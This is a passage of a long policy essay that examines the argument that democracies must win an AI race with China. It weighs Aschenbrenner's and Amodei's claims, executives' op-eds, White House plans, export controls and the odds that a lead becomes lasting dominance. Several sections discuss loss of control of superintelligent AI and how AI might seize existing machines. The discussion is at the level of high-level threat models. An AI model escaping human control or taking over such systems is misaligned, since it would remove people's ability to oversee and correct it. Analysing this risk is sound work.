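The deal suits someone unsure which values are right, since it leaves different political systems in place. But it does nothing to improve error correction inside China, where the party could use ordinary AI for surveillance and censorship while shared medicine and economic growth made its rule more popular. Aschenbrenner's plan therefore belongs to the defensive version of the argument. If it worked, it would protect today's free countries from conquest by a dictatorship, but more than a billion people in China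 would still live under one.

### Objections to the nuclear analogy and the wartime framing

In *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, Tabarrok (2024) objected that AGI might be "intelligence on tap", an input to thousands of products like electricity, rather than something like a bomb. Governments would certainly fight to control a single all-powerful machine. But they keep their military secrets without owning the electricity industry, and perhaps they could keep them without owning the AI industry either.

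One reader replied to Tabarrok that electricity never had a bottleneck that a government could guard. Nuclear weapons have one because enriching uranium is difficult and hard to hide, and advanced AI may have one in the chips and enormous data centres it needs. The export controls suggest that the US government agrees. Both views have since proved partly right. Ordinary businesses now buy AI as a general input, but the US government has restricted the strongest models on security grounds.

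Other critics accepted that the government might behave as Aschenbrenner predicted, but blamed him for making it more likely. In *Against Aschenbrenner*, GideonF (2024) argued that an issue becomes a matter of national security only when influential people persuade others to treat it as one. Emergency measures then become acceptable, and a race can begin even if the supposed rival is not racing. The post draws on work by the political scientist Nathan Sears, who studied ten attempts to deal with threats to all of humanity, from the atomic bomb to climate change. Sears found that they failed when the great powers put national survival ahead of the common danger.

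The criticism is fair, because although Aschenbrenner said he was only describing what was coming, he also urged readers to bring it about sooner. The history of nuclear non-proliferation is harder to interpret. GideonF counts it among the partial successes of putting humanity first, while Aschenbrenner cites it as proof that an arms agreement needs American power behind it. Both can be right, since the 1968 treaty needed Soviet cooperation as well as American protection for allies that agreed to go without nuclear weapons.

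*The AI guys meet national security*, a June 2024 commentary, argued that it was odd to predict an unrecognisable world and then fear mainly China, and questioned why a superintelligence would care about nationality. This objection has force if nobody can control superintelligence, but if somebody can, it matters a great deal who that is. The commentary also warned that people who questioned the race would soon be accused of disloyalty.

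Kannegieter made a related point, that leaders who believe the next three years will decide everything can justify almost anything. His examples came from the Cold War, when fear of communism ruined careers in the United States and led the country into Vietnam and into supporting coups in Latin America. He also argued that the deadline was false, because language models could not reason and invented too many facts to do research. Advances in AI have since made those doubts outdated, but his warning about panic still applies, and is more relevant if the deadline is real.

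In March 2025 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and two co-authors criticized the Manhattan Project analogy on grounds of military strategy. Fortune (2025) reported their argument that such a project for AI assumes rivals "will acquiesce to an enduring imbalance" when they might act to stop it. By then the idea had support in Washington. Semafor's *Tech leaders warn against Manhattan Project-style super-intelligent AI race* (2025) noted that a congressional commission had proposed such a project in November 2024, and that the energy secretary, Chris Wright, was calling the AI race the "new Manhattan Project". Aschenbrenner had foreseen the danger of sabotage and wanted to offer the deal partly to prevent it. But China would have the most reason to attack before the offer came, while it still had something to gain.

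### The forecasts in late 2026

Aschenbrenner expected American companies to have much better algorithms than China's, unless China stole them. He thought China had a reasonable chance of mass-producing good AI chips within a few years, and expected it to build power stations and data centres faster than the United States. China has not made enough of those chips, so its capacity to generate electricity has helped it less than he feared.

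He also wrote that America should assume it would face an all-out Chinese effort to build AGI. Observers disagree about whether it does. For *How did Leopold do?* (2026), Jamie Harris had Anthropic's Claude model grade the essay's predictions. One reader commented that the predictions had held up well, except perhaps for the race with China. DeepSeek and its competitors have come close to the American companies without any visible equivalent of the Project.

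They have also published many of their models for anyone to download. Aschenbrenner had expected such open models to fall a couple of years behind as the leading companies stopped sharing their methods. *Situational Awareness a Two Year Scorecard* (2026) calls this prediction his clearest mistake, because the best open models, most of them Chinese, are only months behind. His plan called for a lead of about two years, and he warned that a two-month lead would leave no margin for safety. As of late 2026, the United States is ahead, but by much less than his plan requires.

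His most urgent forecast was that American laboratories would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months, or by June 2026. Nobody outside the intelligence services can fully check this, since successful spying leaves little public evidence. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, found the supply chain insecure too, and warned that a national project might equip its data centres with Chinese components that contain hidden vulnerabilities. According to War on the Rocks, the consultancy also judged that Chinese intelligence probably already had access to important intellectual property, including model weights, and that some attacks costing less than $20,000 could paralyse a data centre.

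If that judgement is correct, the stolen secrets have not closed the gap, perhaps because China lacks the chips to use them. The best-documented form of copying is distillation, which requires no break-in because the companies sell access to their models' outputs.

Aschenbrenner was probably too optimistic in thinking that companies could protect their methods by watching the few dozen people who needed to know each one. RAND has since concluded that such insights are far harder to contain than model weights, because they are scattered across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. According to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, even protecting the weights from foreign governments would take security "never seen before". A government project would also face the difficulties of protecting both its methods and its weights.

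Dubach counted eight of Aschenbrenner's technical and infrastructure forecasts that had come true by May 2026 and eight other forecasts that had failed. The failed ones included a merger of the laboratories, trillions of dollars from Congress, a coalition of democracies and tighter export controls. It was a little early to call these failures, since Aschenbrenner's window for the Project runs to 2028, and Washington acted against chip smuggling and distillation in November 2026. But the companies have not merged, and Amodei was still calling for a coalition of democracies in June.

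The government has also limited access to private companies' models. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic had suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers after officials found that its capabilities were similar to those of Anthropic's models. Washington can therefore decide who may use a company's best model without owning the company or paying for its chips. Aschenbrenner could count this as an early stage of the Project, but his forecast is hard to disprove because he predicted only that the government would take control in some form. The same article described an open letter in which AI researchers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing AI down, the kind of cooperation that Aschenbrenner had dismissed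 as fanciful.

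## Executives' op-eds and the official versions of the argument

Newspaper op-eds by AI executives, a recommendation to Congress and a series of White House documents brought the argument to a wider public. These texts were much shorter than Aschenbrenner's 165 pages and had little room to explain how an intelligence explosion would work or how a lead would become a decisive advantage. They mostly asserted that the race mattered, then set out what Washington should do. Few said how long a victory would last.

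### Sam Altman's two futures

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, described two possible futures in a Washington Post op-ed on 25 July 2024, "Who will control the future of AI?" In one, the United States and its allies build AI, spread its benefits and give others access to it. In the other, authoritarian governments use it to "cement and expand their power". "There is no third option," he wrote. In an interview for Axios' *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race* (2024), he said that the democratic world needed "to win here" and complained that Washington was not taking the matter seriously enough.

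Altman expected authoritarian governments with a lead in AI to make American and other companies hand over user data, to find new ways of spying on their own citizens, and to build better cyberweapons. None of this requires superintelligence, and he compared AI to electricity and the internet. Altman therefore assumes less than Aschenbrenner, and someone who doubts there will be an intelligence explosion can still accept his argument. But he gives no reason to think the outcome would be permanent. He came closest to giving a time span in an analogy with fibre-optic cables, which he said had let the United States spend "decades at the center of the digital revolution".

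He asked for four things. Companies should improve their security so that nobody can steal model weights or training data. The country should build far more data centres and power stations through partnerships between government and business, and train more engineers. Washington should clarify its rules on export controls and foreign investment, and friendly countries should have easy access to open models. Finally, the world should find new ways to agree on norms for AI, which would mean talking to China.

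For this last task, Altman suggested as models the International Atomic Energy Agency and a network of national AI safety institutes, with a fund to help pay for computing power in countries that accepted democratic rules for AI. He also mentioned ICANN, which manages internet addresses. The US government set it up in 1998, and it is now independent. Its history suggests that other countries may keep following rules they find useful after the leading country loses its advantage, though Altman did not make this point. His wish to negotiate with China is hard to reconcile with "no third option", since rules that both countries accept would be a kind of third option.

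Two years later, *Sam Altman renews his 'democratic AI' pitch* (Stan, 2026) reported that Altman was still presenting the contest as one between democracies and authoritarians. By then he also worried that a single company might end up controlling AI's power, according to Politis' *Sam Altman Reveals His Biggest Fear About Artificial Intelligence*. The Chinese company Moonshot AI had just released Kimi K3, which anybody could download and which was close to the best American models, and some US officials wanted to restrict access to Chinese models. OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia, Google and others signed a letter against restricting open models, but Anthropic did not.

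Kimi K3 is also evidence against part of the 2024 op-ed, in which Altman predicted that authoritarian regimes would "keep a close hold" on AI's benefits. Chinese companies were giving their models away while OpenAI kept its best ones closed. Beijing could order the Chinese companies to stop, so the prediction may yet come true, but for now a developer in a poor country can get more for free from a Chinese company than from OpenAI.

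Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) describes a wider split that summer over whether spreading powerful AI or containing it makes people safer. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia wanted to spread it, while Amodei wanted tighter controls. Altman tried to do both, backing open models while talking to the White House about tools that would let the government slow AI development in an emergency. The executives agreed that America should lead but disagreed about whether a few companies or many people should hold the technology.

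### Amodei and Pottinger on the next four years

Two weeks before Donald Trump returned to office, Amodei and Pottinger (2025) told the incoming administration in a Wall Street Journal op-ed, *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage*, that it could establish a "historic advantage for the U.S. and the free world". Matt Pottinger had been deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term. They argued that a brief lead might matter for a long time.

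They thought that powerful AI would probably arrive by 2027 and that gains in AI would compound, so whoever advanced most in the next four years would be "in a much stronger position in the decades that follow". China could not make enough good chips during those years. The head of ASML had said that restrictions on chip-making equipment would leave China 10 to 15 years behind the West. Export controls would therefore hold China back when a lead was most valuable.

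This claim is about a stronger position over decades rather than a decisive advantage. It depends heavily on the word "compound", which Amodei and Pottinger did not explain. Later that month, Amodei described a mechanism in his essay on DeepSeek, in which AI helps to build smarter AI. But China's gains would compound too, so the United States would pull further ahead only if it improved faster.

Most of the op-ed concerns enforcement. Chinese companies were using shell companies to set up data centres in countries that could still import American chips. Amodei and Pottinger wanted Washington to let such countries have the chips only if they promised not to help China's AI efforts and their data centres met verifiable security standards. They also wanted the government to track exported chips and keep the largest data centres in the United States and its closest partners. Critics of the controls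 expected customers to switch to Chinese chips. Amodei and Pottinger replied that Huawei's chips were much worse, and that Huawei seemed to have none to spare because there was no sizeable cluster of them outside China.

Anthropic made the same argument to Congress. In testimony to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that December, Chhabra (2025) argued that decisions made now would determine whether democracies or authoritarian states built the most important AI systems. He asked senators to remember one point, about access to advanced chips.

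### The commission and the White House

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, went further than either op-ed. According to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, the first of its 32 recommendations was for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The proposal included a role for the Pentagon. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, argued that the first countries to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power.

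That falls well short of a permanent result. The recommendation covered only acquiring AGI, not what the United States should do with it or what would happen once China had it too. The original Manhattan Project is not an encouraging precedent, because it won a lead of only four years.

Two months later, before any such programme began, the Stargate project set out to raise $500 billion in private capital for AI infrastructure, according to GovAI's *Export Controls and Export Promotion*. In the same month, Trump signed an order making it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance".

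The clearest official statement that America must win is The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025), which has "Winning the Race" on its cover. In it, Trump calls it a national security imperative to "achieve and maintain unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", a goal with no end date. The government's web page for the plan predicts that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain economic and security benefits. On this view, winning means having the most customers, suppliers and infrastructure, which a country could do without building superintelligence first.

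Neither passage mentions democracy. Altman and Amodei wanted America to lead in order to protect free societies, whereas the White House presented American dominance as good in itself. The difference matters for the positive version of the argument, because a country can dominate others while becoming less free itself. Allies might also accept American leadership of a coalition more readily than American dominance over everybody.

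Later statements used similar language. TRT World's *Trump signs executive order creating 'Genesis Mission' AI initiative* reports that Trump's order creating the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up scientific discovery with AI, placed the United States in a decisive race. In May 2026 he cancelled the signing of an order on voluntary cooperation between AI companies and the government. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he said, according to Newsday, adding that he did not want to get in the way of that lead. He signed a version the next month without a ceremony.

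That October, Trump also rejected appeals for cooperation with Beijing, despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). The official version differs from the executives' on this point. In 2024, Altman had asked for talks with China, and Amodei wrote in July 2026 that safety testing would have to be global to be effective, which would require the Chinese Communist Party's agreement.

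### How long a victory would last

The table includes the two long essays for comparison.

| Text | Author | Date | What must be won | Stated duration | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness* | Aschenbrenner | June 2024 | Superintelligence and military supremacy | **Lasting** if a dictator wins; for America, long enough to enforce a deal | A government project, then an offer to China |
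| "Who will control the future of AI?" | Altman | July 2024 | Control of AI's future | **Present danger**; no duration given | Security, infrastructure, trade rules, a coalition and talks with China |
| *Machines of Loving Grace* | Amodei | October 2024 | Military superiority for a coalition of democracies | **Lasting**, perhaps an "eternal 1991" | Chip controls, faster scaling and shared benefits |
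| Annual report to Congress | US-China Economic and Security Review Commission | November 2024 | AGI | **Present danger**; no duration given | A Manhattan Project-like programme |
| *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* | Amodei and Pottinger | January 2025 | A lead over the next four years | **Lasting**, for decades | Stricter export controls |
| *America's AI Action Plan* | The White House | July 2025 | Global technological dominance | A goal to "maintain", with no forecast | Innovation, infrastructure and diplomacy |
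| Senate testimony | Chhabra | December 2025 | Democratic rather than authoritarian standards for AI | **Present danger**; no duration given | Chip controls |
| *Our position on open-weights models* | Amodei, for Anthropic | July 2026 | Better models than authoritarian states have | **Lasting** if autocracies win; no claim about democracies | Chip controls, action against distillation, and safety tests |
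| Statements on democratic and open AI | Altman | July 2026 | Wide access to AI, with no single company in control | **Present danger**; no duration given | Open models, and government tools to slow AI |

Only *Machines of Loving Grace* suggests that a democratic victory might last forever, and Amodei called that outcome optimistic. He was more definite about defeat. In Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models*, he wrote that he most feared authoritarian governments building stronger AI than America's and using it to gain "permanent military superiority" or to severely repress their own people.

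There may be a good reason for treating the two sides differently. A dictator with a lead would want to make it permanent, whereas a democratic government might choose not to, or voters might stop it. But democracies that don't make their lead permanent have to stay ahead of each new challenger. That supports the defensive version of the argument but not the positive version, because democracies could lose any of those contests.

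### The charge of self-interest

Most of these texts come from people who stand to gain if Washington agrees with them. Altman asked for public help with data centres and power stations, and OpenAI needs a great many of both. Amodei wants to deny chips to Chinese companies that compete with Anthropic. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that constant promises of AGI sustain investment, and that warnings of existential risk feed the idea of an arms race with China and so strengthen the industry instead of curbing it. It recalls the Reagan administration's Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent a billion dollars on AI in the 1980s, partly out of fear of Japan, and failed to meet its goals. The institute also thought that AGI was mostly marketing. Progress since then has made that much harder to believe, but the companies profit from the race whether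 or not AGI is near.

People within the industry make the charge too. Fortune (2026) reported in August that David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, had accused Amodei of "regulatory capture", meaning that Anthropic was using fear to obtain strict rules that only it could easily follow. Altman compared Anthropic's warnings to announcing that you have built a bomb and then selling a bomb shelter for $100 million. His own op-ed had raised the suspicion that he was using the race to get less regulation. GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* found in it an undertone that the government should trust the industry to regulate itself.

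A company's commercial motive for making an argument does not make the argument wrong, however. Readers can check much of the case for export controls without relying on the companies, by counting the chips China makes and imports. Motives matter more where readers have to take a company's word, for example about what its unreleased models can do.

The industry's interests also differ. Chip controls cost Nvidia sales, and The Wall Street Journal's *Scrapping AI Export Controls Is Self-Defeating* (2025) blames Huang's lobbying for the government's decision to let Nvidia sell H20 chips to China again. American Compass, a conservative think tank, called selling AI chips to China a "short-term profit grab". This counters the claim that the whole industry invented the race for money. It is a weaker defense of Anthropic, which buys many chips but doesn't sell them, because the controls weaken its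 Chinese competitors and may leave more chips for buyers outside China.

A better test is whether companies support measures that would hurt them. Anthropic wants mandatory safety tests for its own models as well as other companies', although Sacks would reply that smaller rivals would find the tests harder to pass. Amodei also opposes banning American businesses from using Chinese open models, though he admits a ban would protect companies like his from competition.

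Government controls have hurt Anthropic. The export controls that led it to suspend Fable 5 in 2026 required a licence for any foreign national who used the model, including the company's own employees. The government lifted them around the start of July (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic's Fable model is back*). *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, a commentary that calls the danger exaggerated, suggests that Anthropic's warnings had made such restrictions more likely. The episode shows that alarming the government can hurt a company's business, though Anthropic may not have expected that when it issued the warnings.

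Torres (2026), in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, objects that AI companies talk about respecting democracy while deploying extremely dangerous technology without the public's consent. 404 Media had similarly criticised Amodei for reducing the future to a choice between an all-powerful AI owned by Americans and one owned by the Chinese. Altman's op-ed is open to Torres's objection because he credited the lead of "democratic AI" to a political system that empowered American companies, entrepreneurs and academics to build it. AI can be democratic in that sense without voters having any say in what the companies build.

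## The argument laid out premise by premise

None of the authors sets out the whole argument in order. Aschenbrenner explains how the United States might win, and Amodei adds the hope that a democratic victory could last. Put together, their texts give a positive version with seven premises:

1. Superintelligence is coming soon, whoever builds it.
2. The first to have it can gain a decisive advantage before others catch up.
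3. The builder keeps control of it.
4. Rivals submit or bargain, and do not fight or sabotage.
5. The winning coalition stays democratic.
6. The order it builds lasts indefinitely.
7. That order is much better for the long-term future than the alternative.

If all seven premises are true, a democratic coalition that gets superintelligence first will secure a free world for a very long time, and helping it do so is enormously valuable. The first six premises are predictions, while the seventh compares the value of different futures. The list doesn't include a prediction that democracies will get there first, because supporters want governments and companies to make that happen. The next five sections test premises 2 to 7 in order, taking the last two together.

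### What the authors assert and what they imply

Amodei gives the clearest statement of the premise that superintelligence is coming no matter who builds it. In January 2026 he wrote that the creation of powerful AI "was probably inevitable the instant humanity invented the transistor", and that if democracies stopped, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going". He reasoned that the method is simple, the rewards are huge and nobody can enforce a ban. This premise combines a claim about timing with a claim that no single country can prevent the outcome. The second claim matters more for policy, because if China would stop when America stopped, America would not be forced to race. In *The Hopium Wars*, Tegmark suggests that the premise is partly self-fulfilling, since the West's decision to race "virtually guarantees that China will too".

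*Situational Awareness* states the premise of decisive advantage in absolute terms: "those who have it will wield complete dominance over those who don't." Aschenbrenner applies this even to countries with nuclear weapons. Amodei is less sure. He compared a conflict between a country with powerful AI and one without it to a war between humans and mice, but he said only that he could not be confident nuclear deterrence would hold. The leader must also gain this advantage "before others catch up," so a two-year lead is decisive only if the leader can turn better AI into usable military power in less than two years.

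The premise that the builder keeps control of the AI appears mostly as a goal or an assumption. Amodei wrote in November 2026, "I believe it is possible to build AI safely", and added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. But the argument depends on the stronger claim that the winner will build it safely while competing with China. In his 2024 paragraph on the coalition, Amodei assumes control, describing what democracies would do with their AI without discussing whether it would obey them.

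Tegmark denies this premise. He thinks people are closer to building AGI than to working out how to control it, so he calls the contest a suicide race and argues that it would end in disaster for both sides, whichever finished first. If he is right, the premises about bargaining, democracy and permanence no longer matter, because no human coalition would win.

Bauschard sees a contradiction between Amodei's warning that AI might escape human control and his seeming assumption, when he writes about China, that Chinese AI would obey Beijing. The passage Bauschard quotes from the September 2026 essay partly resolves this. Amodei says there that Chinese projects would run risks that American companies are carefully preventing, and that "even if they avoid those risks" they could dominate democracies militarily. By this reasoning, a Chinese lead is dangerous in both cases, though the first depends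 on American companies really being more careful.

Aschenbrenner and Amodei both expect rivals to give in. Aschenbrenner writes that they will know "their only option is to come to the table", and Amodei hoped in 2024 that they would eventually be "better off taking the same bargain as the rest of the world". These passages describe a time when the lead is already beyond dispute, but the premise also has to hold in the months before that, when Aschenbrenner expects that "the incentives for first-strikes will be tremendous".

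Neither author asserts that the winning coalition will stay democratic, though Amodei implies it by calling the winners "a coalition of democracies" throughout his plan. Both sound worried when they discuss the question directly. In January 2026, Amodei called democracies "the immune system we need to fight autocracies" and warned that, like an immune system, they might turn on the people they protect. He noted that some of the safeguards against this were already eroding in some democracies. Aschenbrenner feared that the winners would be tempted to crush dissent.

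Amodei's hope for an "eternal 1991" is almost the only direct support for an order that lasts indefinitely. Aschenbrenner says that the race will decide whether freedom and democracy "can survive for the next century and beyond". Another century of freedom would be a great achievement, but it is a tiny fraction of the billions of years that Bostrom considers. Anthropic came close to rejecting the premise in May 2026, when it described an "ongoing contest for advantage" with no finish line.

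Finally, Amodei wrote in 2024 that AI-powered authoritarianism "seems too terrible to contemplate". That supports the last premise if the only alternative to a democratic victory is a dictatorship. But democracies and autocracies might also check each other, or agree to develop AI slowly, and the argument needs separate reasons to prefer a democratic victory to each of those outcomes. The long-term part of the premise is only implied. Bostrom estimated how much the far future might be worth but did not compare political systems, and the writers who do compare them do not estimate what a free order would be worth over millions of years.

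### The shorter, defensive argument

The defensive version needs only three premises:

- Superintelligence is coming soon, whoever builds it.
- An authoritarian state that had it first could entrench itself for a very long time, and perhaps extend its rule abroad.
- A democratic lead would prevent this.

The first premise is the same as before, but the others are weaker claims. The second is only that a dictatorship *could* entrench itself. Aschenbrenner admits that he does not know the Chinese Communist Party's intentions, and allows that it might behave responsibly abroad even with superintelligence. His case for a lead still holds, because people take precautions against dangers that may never materialise. The positive version needs more than a possibility, because a coalition that merely *could* stay democratic has not secured a free future.

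The third premise is weaker because preventing something is usually easier than building its opposite. To stop Beijing from dominating the world, democracies have to remain too strong to conquer, but they do not have to make other countries free, design a lasting constitution or persuade China's leaders to accept a bargain.

This premise is still bigger than it looks, because it includes some of the premises on the longer list. A democratic lead would not prevent a lasting AI-powered dictatorship if the leading democracy became one. If the leader lost control of its AI, there might be no dictator, but nobody would count that as a success. The defensive version therefore also depends on the leader controlling its AI and staying democratic, though only relative to the alternative. Its supporters can admit that an American government might abuse superintelligence, provided they think a Chinese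 one would be more likely to, and that hurrying adds to the risk of losing control, provided it removes a larger risk of permanent tyranny.

A temporary lead may also only postpone the danger of dictatorship. If China catches up in 2035, the danger will return unless something else protects against it by then, such as better defences, an agreement that both sides can verify, or a different government in Beijing. Using the time to build AI more carefully, as Amodei proposed, would help keep AI under control but would not hold back a dictatorship once the lead was gone.

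### Why locking in tyranny is different from locking in freedom

If a dictator could use superintelligence to make tyranny permanent, he would do it by finding and stopping everyone who might change it. A democracy could not make freedom permanent this way, because people in a free society can criticise their rulers, organise against them and vote them out. A government that used superintelligence to stop everybody who wanted a change would end the freedom it meant to preserve.

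Aschenbrenner's argument faces this difficulty, though he doesn't quite state it. He hopes the winners will let different values flourish, but that depends on them choosing not to use the power that makes lock-in possible. A democracy could use that power only against foreign invaders and coup plotters, but voters could then still elect a government that abolished elections.

Someone has to establish permanent tyranny only once, if it is possible at all, while a free society has to avoid it in every generation. If a free society has a 1% chance of turning into a permanent tyranny each decade, it has about a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37) and about one chance in 23,000 of lasting ten thousand. For freedom to last indefinitely, the risk would have to keep shrinking towards zero, not just stay small. Anyone who expects that needs a reason unrelated to how secure a dictator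 might be.

Protection from outside attack does carry over, because the drones and cyberdefences that could make a dictatorship hard to invade could do the same for a democracy. This supports the defensive version of the argument.

### "Must win" and "must not lose"

Aschenbrenner writes that "the United States must win" and that if America and its allies fail to, "we risk it all". He treats any result short of victory as a defeat. Amodei used similar language in January 2026, when he wanted democracies to "comfortably beat the autocracies". By November his wording had changed to "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

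Taken literally, the November sentence allows many outcomes. Democracies might build superintelligence two years or two weeks before China, both sides might build it at the same time, or nobody might ever build it. Only a long lead would give the democracies much chance of dominance. Amodei rejects a pause, so he does prefer some of these outcomes to others. But in the second of his two essays on pacing, he also favours slower development and cooperation with Beijing on safety, and both policies suit a country trying not to fall behind better than one trying to dominate.

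Bauschard shows that someone can accept "must not lose" and still reject much of the case for winning. He agrees that the United States cannot stop while China continues, and that it needs weapons and defences to match China's. But he calls the step from China having better models to China dominating the world an "incomplete link chain". He thinks a lead matters when it produces a specific gap, such as one side being able to carry out cyberattacks that the other can neither detect nor recover from. On that view, democracies should find and close such gaps, which is a more limited task than being far ahead in everything.

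### Would a balance of power be enough?

If the aim is only to stop a dictatorship from winning, democracies might settle for being about as strong as China. The Cold War offers some support for this. Neither superpower could safely attack the other for most of it, and the democracies survived. The Soviet collapse, which Amodei would like to make eternal, even happened under a rough nuclear balance, so it did not require one side to have a decisive advantage.

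Aschenbrenner doubts that a balance could last once superintelligence was close. If a lead of months could become permanent, each side would have only a short time to stop the other from pulling away, and would be tempted to disable its rival's data centres. Large nuclear arsenals made small leads unimportant in the Cold War, and a balance in AI would need something that did the same. If AI-driven research gives the leader a runaway advantage, as Amodei fears, parity may last only briefly before one side wins.

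Parity might also make both sides reckless. Amodei told the China and technology publication ChinaTalk that if the two countries were "neck and neck at every stage", it would be rational for both to keep pushing the technology. Anthropic similarly warned in *2028* that companies in a close race would feel pressure to release models without prudent safety tests, and that governments might hesitate to regulate them. This is a good objection to an unrestrained race between equals, but it has less force if they have agreed on limits and can check each other's compliance. Amodei proposed in September 2026 that democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible", though he wanted the United States to keep its lead while doing so.

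In January 2026, Amodei gave another reply, one that applies even to a perfectly stable balance of power. He wrote that the world might split into autocratic spheres, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. No power could overpower the others, but "each power could still internally repress their own population", and the people would have no powerful AI to resist with. He concluded that the world must prevent AI-enabled autocracy even if no single country would take over.

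The defensive version can therefore have two different aims. One is to protect free countries from conquest, which a stable balance of power would achieve. The other is to prevent a lasting AI-powered dictatorship anywhere, including in China. Neither a balance nor a mere lead over China would achieve that, because the coalition would have to be strong enough to change how a nuclear-armed government treats its own citizens, and willing to use that strength. Amodei accepts something like this when he writes that a coalition with predominance in AI could "limit their AI totalitarian abuses". Aschenbrenner's deal promises China noninterference, so Amodei's reply counts as much against Aschenbrenner's plan as against a balance of power.

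The comparison with Orwell also assumes that the democracies have fallen. All three superstates in the novel are tyrannies, including the one that contains Britain and the United States. A balance between China and a coalition that stayed democratic would leave part of the world free. If the coalition turned on its own citizens, a lead over China would not help them and would leave their governments with fewer rivals to fear.

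*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions whether repression inside China is a reason for others to race. It argues that authoritarianism is an internal characteristic of a country, and that anyone assessing a foreign threat should ask whether the country is aggressive. It points out that Amodei himself expects the Chinese people to suffer most from their government's use of AI. The distinction is useful because many arguments for racing assume that an autocratic country is dangerous to others, without any evidence about its foreign policy. But Anthropic notes that China exports surveillance technology, which has helped autocrats elsewhere stifle dissent. And people who care about humanity as a whole, as longtermists do, have no reason to ignore a permanent tyranny just because its victims all live in one country.

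Whether a balance of power is good enough depends partly on how stable it would be and partly on whom the argument is meant to protect. An American who wants only to remain free could accept a stable balance. Someone who wants to spare more than a billion people in China a dictatorship they could never overthrow would have to reject it and support something much more ambitious than defence.

### Combining the probabilities

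Each premise may sound likely even when the whole argument is not. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of the six predictions in the positive version has an 80% chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are. The chance that all six are true is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26,

or about 26%. With the three premises of the defensive version it is 0.8³ ≈ 0.51, or about 51%. For the positive version to have an even chance, each of its six predictions would need a probability of about 89%.

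The probability of each premise has to be estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. For the premise that the coalition stays democratic, this means assuming that it already has a decisive advantage and AI that obeys it. Its leaders would face temptations that no elected government has faced, so the record of ordinary democracies may be too encouraging. In other cases, assuming the earlier premises makes a later one more likely. An order that had already survived the arrival of superintelligence without a war or a coup might be more durable than most.

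Multiplying the probabilities can also mislead, because anyone can make a claim look improbable by splitting it into enough steps and assigning each a little doubt. And the 26% is the chance of only one route to a lasting free world. Democracies might have to fight a war and still win it, or freedom might spread without anyone gaining a decisive advantage.

If a premise of the positive version fails, the promised world does not arrive by that route, but if either of the first two premises of the defensive version fails, that is good news because the threat was not real. With the same illustrative numbers, there is a 20% chance that superintelligence isn't coming soon, and a 16% chance that it is but would not let an authoritarian state entrench itself (0.8 × 0.2). There is only about a 13% chance that the danger is real and a democratic lead would not prevent it (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2).

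Even if 26% is right, it does not show that democracies should give up the race. A patient may sensibly choose an operation that works a quarter of the time if every other treatment is worse. All the numbers are invented. The table values a lasting free world at 100, a future that nobody has locked in at 50, and both permanent tyranny and loss of control at 0.

| Policy | Lasting free world | Unsettled future | Permanent tyranny or loss of control | Expected value |
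|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let an authoritarian state win | 5% | 25% | 70% | 17.5 |
| Race as fast as possible | 26% | 34% | 40% | 43 |
| Slow down but stay ahead | 20% | 60% | 20% | 50 |

In the table, racing is far better than letting an authoritarian state win, although it has a 74% chance of failing to produce a lasting free world. Slowing down is better still, because it avoids more of the disasters, even though it is less likely than racing to lead to a lasting free world. Supporters of the race often compare only the first two options. The ranking could change with different numbers. If slowing down let China catch up more often, so that the chance of disaster rose from 20% to 40% and the chance of an unsettled future fell to 40%, the expected value of slowing down would drop to 40 and racing would come out ahead.

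A commenter on *The Hopium Wars* thought the crux was whether loss of control is a greater danger than almost eternal authoritarianism. The commenter put Amodei's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5–25%, and guessed that Amodei would put the chance of eternal authoritarianism at 50–75% if nobody acted to prevent it. Someone who held those estimates and thought the two outcomes equally bad could accept a race that raised the risk of losing control by ten percentage points if it lowered the risk of authoritarianism by more than ten. Tegmark would reject that trade because he thinks racing makes loss of control by far the most likely result.

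## Whether a lead in AI becomes dominance before rivals catch up

A lead in AI becomes dominance only if the leader can turn better AI into overwhelming power before its rival has comparable AI. The outcome therefore depends on both how quickly the leader can gain that power and how quickly the rival can catch up.

### From better software to overwhelming power

The leader can advance fastest in software. A company that automates its own AI research needs no new factories at first, and it can use the resulting models for hacking, planning or weapons design as soon as it has trained them. In his January 2026 essay, Amodei imagined 50 million geniuses appearing around 2027 who think ten times as fast as we do. He thought the best objection to the idea that they could dominate the world was that they would have no bodies, but replied that they could take control of existing machines, such as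 self-driving cars, and speed up the development of robots.

Designing a million drones is much quicker than making them, because the leader has to mine materials, build factories and assemble the parts. AI could speed this up too if robots built factories that made more robots. *Situational Awareness* suggests that this loop could raise economic growth to tens of percent a year, so that within a decade at most the leader's economy would "trounce" the others. But a decade is much longer than the one- to three-year lead that Aschenbrenner thought could be as decisive as American technology was in the Gulf War.

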